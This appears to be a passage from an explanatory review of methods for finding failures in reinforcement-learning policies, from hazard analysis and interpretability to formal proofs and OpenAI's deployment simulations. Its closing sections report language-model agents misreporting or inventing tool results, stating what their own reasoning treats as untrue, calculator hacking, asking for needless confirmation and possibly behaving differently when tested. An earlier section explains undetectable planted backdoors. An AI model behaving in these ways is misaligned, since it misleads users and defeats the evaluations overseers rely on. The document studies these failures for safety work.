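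The filter works even if no one understands the network, but it depends on correct information about the aircraft's surroundings and on someone having written the right conditions. The analysis looks for ways either could go wrong. Its list of 14 common causes of hazards includes the loss of GPS, which could leave the filter without reliable positions. Further protection would come from a monitor that returns control to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds certain limits, and from a safety pilot who can take over at any time.

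Hobbs and colleagues also found conditions that were desirable but not strict enough for the filter. For example, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead aircraft's tail when the two are close, and should not linger in the lead's jet wash. They had defined success as staying near the right position for long enough, so a wingman could succeed even if it loitered in the jet wash on the way, much as the drone succeeded despite passing too close to the tree. They proposed using these conditions in training, and an evaluator could also report how often the policy breaks them.

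### Looking for causes in the training process

If a policy's internal workings cannot explain its actions, its training may help explain them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modelled only the system in operation, and none analysed the network's internals. The paper proposes DeepSTPA, which also treats the developers as controllers and extends the control structure to the training process and the layers of the network.

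The hazard analysis was applied to an emergency brake trained by deep reinforcement learning. The unsafe actions it listed included a developer writing an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal, and choosing the wrong training settings. This is a real gain, because an analysis of the finished car alone would not include either action.

Qi and colleagues' findings about the network itself are less helpful. For example, they find that a layer may discard too much of the image, and that the network's highest estimate of future reward may differ from the true value. Both findings could apply to almost any network of this type, and neither indicates when this car would fail to brake. They rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive at identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, but these are their own qualitative ratings, and they do not count the failures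 each method found. They also rate the time and cost of DeepSTPA as high.

More recent work extends the approach to advanced AI systems and the organizations that run them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system may operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. It predicts that unsafe timing will be especially hard to prevent when an AI acts much faster than the people supervising it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities of the model in use, and that the system must detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. As with the XQ-58A, these results concern the system around the AI.

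### The skill of the analysts

STPA depends heavily on the people who carry it out. Bowers and Thomas held three sessions totalling 11 days, including training, and recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with operators and system experts present. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to complete two analyses, including one of an artificial pancreas controlled by reinforcement learning.

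SAE J3307, released in March 2025, is an industry standard for the method. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit that used the standard to find out why one project had made little progress. The audit pointed to weak facilitation, gaps in the team's training and the lack of a plan. These reasons are plausible, and a standard makes it possible to check them. But it is hard to learn how well the method works if it gets credit for good results and the team always gets blamed for poor ones. A fairer test would give several trained teams a policy with known failures and count how many each team anticipates.

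### Deciding what to measure

A hazard analysis and a failure search can each supply something the other lacks. The search needs a quantity to minimize or maximize, and the analysis can provide one. In the drone study, the researchers turned the separation hazard into a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\min} - d}{d_{\min}}$$

Here d is the measured distance to the obstacle and d_min is the required 0.25 metres. A drone that passes at 0.20 metres gets a penalty of −1, and one that passes at 0.05 metres gets −4. Both flights count the same toward the success rate. A search guided by success would get no guidance from the 20 baseline flights, much like the reward-guided searches on Cart Pole. A search guided by distance could start from the closest pass and vary the wind and the tree's position to bring the drone closer. Senczyszyn and colleagues used a fixed grid instead, and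 leave choosing disturbances adaptively to future work.

Testers can also use the analysis to decide where to search. According to the handbook, analysts can use loss scenarios to define test cases. For example, the scenario of a late avoiding manoeuvre might lead a tester to vary the drone's speed as it approaches the tree. Analysts can also use search results to correct the analysis. The handbook says that if an unsafe action fits none of the listed hazards, a hazard may be missing. For instance, if testers found that the drone dropped its package on a path, the analysts would need to add a hazard before they could count how often this happened.

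Even a well-chosen measure can miss the hazard if it relies on the same sensors as the policy. The drone's penalty used the distance measured by its laser sensor. If that sensor failed to detect a thin branch, the policy would not avoid the branch and the penalty would not reflect how close the drone had come. In a simulator, the evaluator can calculate the true distance from the positions of the drone and the branch, as long as the simulated forest includes thin branches.

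## What can be learned by opening the network?

STPA explains little about why a policy acts as it does, because nobody has labelled the network's parts. A researcher with white-box access can try to label them, copy the policy into a more readable form, or prove that the policy never takes a certain action in a certain range of situations. These methods have mostly explained failures that testers already knew about, but they have sometimes revealed new ones. The clearest examples of new failures come from proofs.

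### Maps of what the network responds to

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games. They blurred a small patch of the screen, ran the network again and measured how much its scores for the possible actions changed:

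$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

Here z_a is the score for action a on the original screen, and z'_a is its score after the blur. If the scores for left, stay and right are 2, 0 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0 and 2, the ball's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring an empty corner might change no scores, which gives a saliency of zero. Repeating this across the screen produces the map. The method needs the action scores but not the weights, so a vendor could allow it without handing over the network.

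The researchers' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. The maps indicated that while the agent lined up this shot, its choices depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. From watching it play, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They now concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. They didn't test it against a different opponent, which would have shown whether they were right.

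In a more controlled experiment, researchers trained agents to copy an expert player. For some agents, a row of pixels at the top of the screen revealed the expert's next move, while for a control group the same pixels were random. All the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but saliency maps showed a clear difference.

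They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 11 students correctly chose the control agent. After watching videos with the maps added, 18 did, but the other 13 chose the wrong agent or could not tell.

So a saliency map can reveal a dependence that doesn't show up in ordinary play. In this case, though, the researchers had planted the hint and knew where to look. Scrambling the hint pixels would very likely have exposed the problem without a map, but a tester would first have had to think of doing it.

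The researchers also used the maps to help explain a failure that the scores had already shown. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly, and the maps showed that they responded to the maze's corridors but not to the ghosts chasing them. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost earned zero points rather than a penalty.

### Testing the explanation by changing the game

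A saliency map shows which parts of its input a network is sensitive to, and people then supply their own explanation of why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps of reinforcement learning agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

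Atrey and her co-authors tested three explanations using a version of the Atari games that lets a researcher change the game state directly. Moving the bricks or an enemy this way produces an ordinary screen, whereas blurring a patch produces one that could never occur in play, so the network's response to it may mean little.

The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight the area around it, so researchers had inferred that the agents aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. It also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlighting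 depended heavily on where the tunnel was, and aiming at tunnels does not explain that.

The second explanation came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies near the player seemed to have higher saliency, suggesting that the agent had learned to watch for close threats. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found little relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but it almost disappeared (−0.03) when the researchers moved the enemy themselves.

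The third test matters most for safety. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the agent's character, although the display has no effect on the game. The researchers froze the displayed score, randomized it, kept resetting it to zero or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early. The maps looked almost the same each time, so an evaluator could not have used them to tell which change would reduce the reward most.

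Even so, the map had drawn attention to the score, which few testers would otherwise have thought of changing. Saliency maps can therefore partly solve the problem seen in CoinRun, where someone first had to think of moving the coin. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest experiments, not to replace them.

### Features in a CoinRun agent

Mechanistic interpretability goes further than saliency maps. It is the attempt to work out what the components inside a network compute. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) applied it to a CoinRun agent. They ran a few thousand game screens through the network and looked for groups of neurons that tended to be active together. For each group, they collected the pieces of screen that activated it most. Many of the groups were features, meaning that each responded to one kind of object, such as a coin, an enemy or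 a buzzsaw.

The researchers then estimated how much each detected object raised or lowered the critic's prediction of success at each step of an episode.

The agent failed in fewer than one level in 100, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory, so it steered towards the buzzsaw as if it were gone and could not turn back in time. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, and they explained each failure only after it happened. These explanations can still suggest new tests, such as placing buzzsaws behind moving enemies and measuring how often the agent hits them.

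Hilton and colleagues also found mistakes that had caused no failure. They searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one such moment, the critic's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network had mistaken the crouching agent itself for a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single time step and did not change the agent's actions, so measuring its success rate would not have revealed them.

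#### Editing the weights

To check their account of the features, the researchers edited the network's weights to make it ignore buzzsaws and, separately, enemies moving left. If they had understood the features correctly, each edit should cause one kind of failure without affecting the others. The table shows what percentage of 10,000 levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
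|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits produced the specific failures the researchers had predicted, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a map. The increase for enemies moving right is not surprising, because enemies can change direction.

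The last row shows how incomplete the account was. An agent that could not see buzzsaws would fail about 32% of levels because of them, while the edited agent failed about 13%. The edit therefore produced only two-fifths of the effect of blindness, and further attempts reached at most about half without damaging other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the researchers had not found. An analyst who concluded from this feature alone that the agent would miss a particular buzzsaw could easily have been wrong.

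The analysis also found a feature for coins, which raised the critic's value estimate. This finding did not reveal that CoinRun agents may run past a coin that has been moved. Langosco and colleagues discovered that by moving the coin.

#### Narrow training makes a network harder to read

Hilton and colleagues found many readable features only when the agent had trained on many different levels. They varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then scored how consistently each feature picked out one kind of object and whether its effect on the critic made sense. With 100 training levels, they judged 20% of the features readable on average, and the agents completed about 63% of new levels. With 100,000 training levels, they judged 84% readable, and the agents completed 99% of new levels.

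The scores were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable, while the other judged 8.75% readable. The researchers call the link between varied training and readable features highly unproven. If it holds, the policies most likely to fail in new situations would also be the hardest to inspect by reading their features.

### Reading an agent's plan

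Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels.

The network's memory contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 store the agent's plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. An observer who knows this can read the planned route before the agent moves.

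To check this, the researchers erased what the plan channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved dropped by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 11%, while erasing 37 plan channels chosen at random lowered it by 41%. In another test, they overwrote the numbers in the channels for box and agent movement to make the agent choose a different action. This succeeded in 88% of cases.

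The researchers also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. It starts short pieces of route at the boxes and at the targets, and extends them square by square until they meet. If a piece runs into a wall, the wall adds a negative number, which spreads back along the piece and erases it so that another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers confirmed the role of the negative numbers by forcing them to be positive at one wall, which made the network plan a route through it.

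#### What the mechanism says about failures

The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards and failed on a 16 by 16 board with a long zigzag route. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend a route by 1.2, the network solved this level and similar ones on boards of up to 25 by 25. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. Changing one mechanism therefore fixed a whole family of failures, which retraining on a few failed levels might not have done.

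Some failures on large boards could come from a change the researchers made to the network. The original network accepts only boards of the size it trained on, so they had to replace its final stage with a simpler one that picks the same action as the original only 78% of the time.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to predict a flaw before they saw it. The reward drops by 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes are better, but the plan channels do not record a route's length. The network favors whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The flaw is harmless because it adds only a few steps.

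If a warehouse cart stored its route in a similar way, a monitor could compare the planned route with workers' positions before the cart moved. There is no guarantee of this, because Sokoban's grid makes a plan easy to recognize, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no label. The researchers did find the same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

### Replacing the network with a tree

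A developer can copy the network's behavior into a simpler policy instead of reading the network itself. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree. The network plays some episodes, and VIPER trains a tree on its actions. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it to states that the network would have avoided. VIPER records what the network would do in those states and trains a new tree on all the data so far. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

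A tree of limited size can't copy every decision, so VIPER concentrates on states where a mistake would be expensive. It gives each state the weight

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. Suppose the worst action costs a cart 1 point in an open aisle and 100 points just before a shelf. A decision before the shelf then counts 100 times as much in the tree's training.

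VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier copying method. They earned perfect scores on CartPole, Atari Pong and a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. But for Atari Pong, the tree received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers, whereas the usual agent sees only pixels. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent methods for readable policies assume that another neural network has already picked out the objects on the screen. That network can also make mistakes, and its rule is unreadable too.

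A tree with hundreds of nodes is also hard to use as an explanation. A person can follow the tests that lead to one action but cannot work through the whole tree, as the same paper points out. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so they could be smaller.

#### The gap between the tree and the network

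A tree can match a network in every state that the copying process visits and differ from it elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a tree to copy the four-neuron braking network, using the network's actions at every whole and half metre. The tree will learn a simple rule, "brake below 10 metres", without the 5-millimetre gap where the network is dangerous. Running the cart on the tree would be an improvement, but if the cart still runs on the network, using the tree to explain it would hide the hazard.

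Comparing the tree and the network in random states doesn't remove this problem. After n comparisons without a disagreement, they could still disagree in about 3/n of the states, by the formula for a test that finds no failures. A proof about the tree therefore protects people only if the tree controls the machine, which is how Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to be used.

### How a proof covers every input in a range

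A test checks one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover every input in a range. The usual method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is a collection of linear formulas, one for each on/off pattern of its neurons. An invented network with two neurons shows how this works. The cart must brake at every distance from 0 to 9 metres, and it brakes when b(d) is positive:

$$b(d) = \text{ReLU}(10-d) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(d-8)$$

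A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, which here is a distance in the range for which b(d) is zero or less. It considers the four ways in which the two neurons can be on or off:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Distances | b(d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 8 metres | 10 − d | at least 2, so the cart brakes |
| on | on | 8 to 9 metres | 26 − 3d | zero or less from 8.67 metres |
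| off | on | 10 metres or more | 16 − 2d | outside the range |
| off | off | none | 0 | impossible |

The second case contains counterexamples. At 9 metres, for instance, b(d) is −1 and the cart does not brake. If the developer changes the weight of 2 to 0.5, the formula in that case becomes 14 − 1.5d, which is 0.5 at 9 metres, so the cart brakes there. No case then contains a counterexample, which proves that the cart brakes at every distance in the range, including untested ones.

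The number of cases doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10^90 cases. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, avoids checking most of them. It first works out which neurons can't change state within the range, such as the first neuron here, which is always on up to 10 metres. While it looks for a solution, it lets a neuron's output temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs such violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

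#### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns uncrewed aircraft of possible collisions. The prototype used 45 networks, each with five inputs (such as the distance to the other aircraft) and 300 ReLU neurons. Each network scored five pieces of advice: carry on, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks were trained to imitate a large table of scores, not by reinforcement learning, but a solver works the same way on both kinds of network.

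The solver proved several properties. For example, it showed that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. It found counterexamples to some other properties. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could handle, but a single proof could take hours. At 300 neurons each, they are also tiny compared with most current policies. The final stage of the Sokoban network alone has about 800,000 weights.

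Someone also has to write down the property, which is possible for inputs such as distance and speed but not for camera images.

### From one decision to a whole episode

The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advice given at one instant. They do not show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on later advice, how the aircraft respond and what the other pilot does. A policy can give acceptable advice at every step and still switch between left and right until it is too late to turn.

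A proof about an episode has to include the environment and use the state after each decision as the input to the next. For a network of 300 neurons and an episode of 200 steps, the solver would have to handle 200 copies of the network, or 60,000 neurons. Another approach is to calculate, for each step, a region certain to contain every state the agent could have reached. These regions have to be slightly too large to avoid missing any reachable state, and the excess compounds. If each step made the region 5% wider than necessary, the region would be about 17,000 times too wide after 200 steps. It would almost certainly include some failure states, so the proof would fail even for a safe policy.

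Mazouni and colleagues describe several tools for policies, all with limits of this kind. One method for policies with memory unrolls the network over time, but it works only for a fixed number of steps and had trouble with larger problems in experiments. Another, ProVe, checks single decisions rather than whole episodes. It splits the input ranges into smaller and smaller pieces until each piece clearly satisfies or breaks the rule, then reports the share that breaks it. For the braking network, ProVe would report 0.05% of the range from 0 to 10 metres. This percentage is not a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how long the cart can stay in the gap when it follows a forklift.

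#### A counterexample in toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues proved that an agent playing toy Pong never loses, however long the game lasts. In this game, the ball bounces off the walls and the agent loses if it misses the ball. They showed that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen always returns there, so the same argument applies again after each return. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a return takes at most 40 steps. The solver therefore had to check 40 linked steps instead of an endless game.

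The tree had earned a perfect score, but verification found a starting position and speed of the ball from which the tree would lose. The researchers then changed the game rather than the policy by making the paddle slightly longer, and the proof succeeded.

Here the proof revealed a failure that the scores had not shown. Feature analysis has a weaker record of finding such failures. The CoinRun researchers mostly began with failures that had already occurred, and the flaw predicted in the Sokoban study delayed the agent by only a few steps. In Amidar, a saliency map led to a real weakness, but researchers needed an experiment to demonstrate it. Proofs can reveal unknown failures because a solver checks every case within a stated range, including cases that nobody suspected.

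This advantage depends on a small policy and an exact description of the environment. Toy Pong has five numbers in its state and no friction. For CartPole, Bastani and colleagues checked only the first ten steps, with simplified physics. In 2026, König and colleagues still could not prove any of their six high-scoring CartPole trees safe for 200 steps. A proof also covers only what the description includes, so a proof that assumes the paddle always moves does not apply when the real paddle sticks.

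### Why partial explanations can mislead

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It concludes that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioral tests handle badly. It lists false confidence from an incomplete or incorrect understanding among the risks. The CoinRun edits show how this could happen, since an analyst could have found a real buzzsaw feature and still overlooked half of what the network uses to detect buzzsaws.

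In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried these methods on a realistic failure. Their agent was a language model with about 7 billion weights that carried out tasks on live websites. At each step it received a list of the actions available on the page, but in about a third of 2,071 steps it chose one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

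The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to predict these mistakes before the model wrote anything. Given one mistaken and one valid step, the probe gave the mistaken one the higher score 80% of the time. They then pushed the model's internal activity along the direction the probe had found. This corrected 85% of the mistakes and spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

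An intervention that helps when a failure is common can do harm when the failure is rare. In 1,000 actions at the agent's normal error rate, this intervention would correct about 277 mistakes and cause about 47. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were mistakes, it would correct eight or nine and cause about 69.

The results also gave little insight into why the mistakes occurred. The intervention lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, which suggests that the probe partly picked up on the format. When the researchers instead adjusted particular components of the network, the best of many combinations corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. The computation seemed to be spread over many components, and the part of the input that mattered differed from case to case. Aghzal and colleagues describe the explanation as partial. A few lines of ordinary code can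 detect this failure by checking whether an action is on a list, so nobody needed to look inside the model to find it.

### Using a probe to estimate risk

A probe can be useful without a full explanation, as long as it detects the condition that makes a policy dangerous. In the example of a car that fails in snow, the black-box tester's difficulty was that snow is rare in tests and common in real use. Srivastava shows how a probe could help. Suppose the probe flags 85% of snowy runs and correctly leaves 95% of other runs unflagged. If it flags a share q of the runs in real use, the true share with snow is

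$$p = \frac{q - (1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1}$$

where α₁ is the 85% and α₀ is the 95%. If the probe flags 21% of runs, then p = (0.21 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.20, so a fifth of real runs involve snow. The tester can combine this with the failure rates with and without snow to estimate the overall failure rate. The rarity of snow in the ordinary tests no longer hides how common it is in use.

Srivastava's theorem gives a number of runs that should be enough to estimate to a chosen accuracy. To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 1.5 million runs from the tests and as many from real use. The number depends on 1/(α₀ + α₁ − 1)², so it grows quickly as the probe gets worse, and a probe no better than guessing gives no information.

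The calculation of p is correct, but the theorem's proof has an error in the next step, which adjusts the two failure rates for the probe's mistakes. If the car always fails in snow and never otherwise, the true failure rate in this example is 20%, but the paper's formula gives about 10%, no matter how many runs the tester collects. A tester can avoid this step by measuring the two rates in separate tests where they know whether there is snow.

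The larger difficulty is that the tester needs a sample of real inputs from deployment, which a developer may not have before release. A substitute, such as recordings from a similar town, adds an error that depends on how much it differs from the real inputs. If the real recordings also show how each run ended, the tester can count the failures without the probe. The method is most useful when the inputs are available but the outcomes are not, for example when a developer has camera footage from a new town but has not yet let the car drive there.

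A developer also has to know what the probe should detect. To train one to detect snow, someone must label examples with and without snow, so they must already suspect that snow is a hazard. The probe can show how much snow matters, but it won't reveal a hazard that nobody suspects.

### Behavior that someone has hidden on purpose

Inspection is weakest against sabotage. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a person who controls a model's training can plant behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the model's outputs can detect this behavior. For some simple kinds of network, even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell the sabotaged model from a normally trained one.

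The result rules out a general method that quickly finds every planted behavior in every network. It does not mean that ordinary training hides behavior in this way. An exact solver would eventually find the planted behavior if the property it checked covered the secret signal, but for such a network the search could take impractically long. A client who suspects a vendor of sabotage therefore cannot rely on receiving the weights, and would be better protected by supervising the training or training the policy independently.

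## What happens with language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text it receives, which can include a developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. Its action is the text it writes next, such as an answer or a command to a tool. An episode is one conversation or task. The model first learns to predict text by training on a large collection of writing. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs more probable if a grader scores them highly. This can encourage the reward-seeking described earlier.

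The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time.

A language-model policy is harder to test than a CartPole policy. A CartPole episode starts from four numbers within known ranges, but a language model accepts any text, so a tester can't spread tests evenly over its inputs. One model also serves a vast number of people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times in every billion. The model may also recognize that it is being tested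 and behave differently.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Nobody can list in advance all the inputs a model will receive, so OpenAI tests new models on inputs from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes the method. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. The share of replies that contain misbehavior is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on real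 conversations with it to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content or unhealthy conversations, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

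The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

#### Which problems get worse

Before a release, a developer wants to know which problems will become more common. OpenAI also tests for this with "Challenging Prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

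Much of the difference comes from the extremism category, where the hard prompts produced an unsafe rate of zero for every model. They therefore predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each of these as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, both were hardly better than chance, with the simulation right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

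#### How often each problem occurs

Forecasting the rate itself is more difficult. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. This accuracy is less impressive because many rates barely change between models. A developer could assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse. The planned test for an overall improvement gave p = 0.66, so it provides no evidence of one.

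Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't know which cases those are until after the release. Looking only at those cases also favors the simulation, because the assumption of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

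| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false reports about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The last two forecasts would have misled a developer because they predicted large improvements in behaviors that got worse.

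#### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain an error this large, because the study had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to replay. At the forecast rate, these would produce three or four replies with calculator hacking, but at the rate observed later they would produce about 70.

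The error could have come from the conversations, because people may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2. It could also have come from the simulation, if the model ran under different conditions in replay than in real use. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This removed the difference in requests, so any remaining error had to come mainly from the simulation.

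Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the simulation. If the simulation had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, which they say they have since corrected. A robot simulator whose floor is always dry has the same problem, but here the developer also runs the real system and can copy it more closely.

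Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the method can find a new kind of misbehavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their automated audit would have found it before release. They call this evidence encouraging but limited, because it is a single case of a fairly common behavior and they looked for it afterwards.

#### How rare a new misbehavior can be

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. To work out what this rules out, they assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The detection threshold θ is then the rate at which fewer than ten cases would turn up only 0.5% of the time:

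$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] = 0.005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx 0.00286\%$$

This threshold is about one reply in 35,000, or 20 expected cases in the sample. A behavior just below it could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. The threshold also depends on the assumption about the audit, and an audit that misses a subtle deception in ten conversations will probably miss it in a hundred.

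OpenAI puts the lowest rate that can be forecast before a release at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for that choice, as in importance sampling. But this would not help if a new tool let the model fail in a way that no old conversation could trigger.

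### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply is easy to replay because it depends mostly on the conversation. An agent's work is harder to replay because it may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, editing them and sending requests over the network. Testers have to give an unreleased model live tools to see what it would do with them, but this risks causing the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

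Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The imitating model could look at the original run, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier tool results. It could also read from network services but not change them.

Another model then received the real and simulated endings of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it also misbehaved at close to the real rates.

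This is good evidence of realism, but weaker evidence that the method can forecast what a new agent will do. The original run helps less when the new model does a task differently, and the new model's most important failures may begin with those differences.

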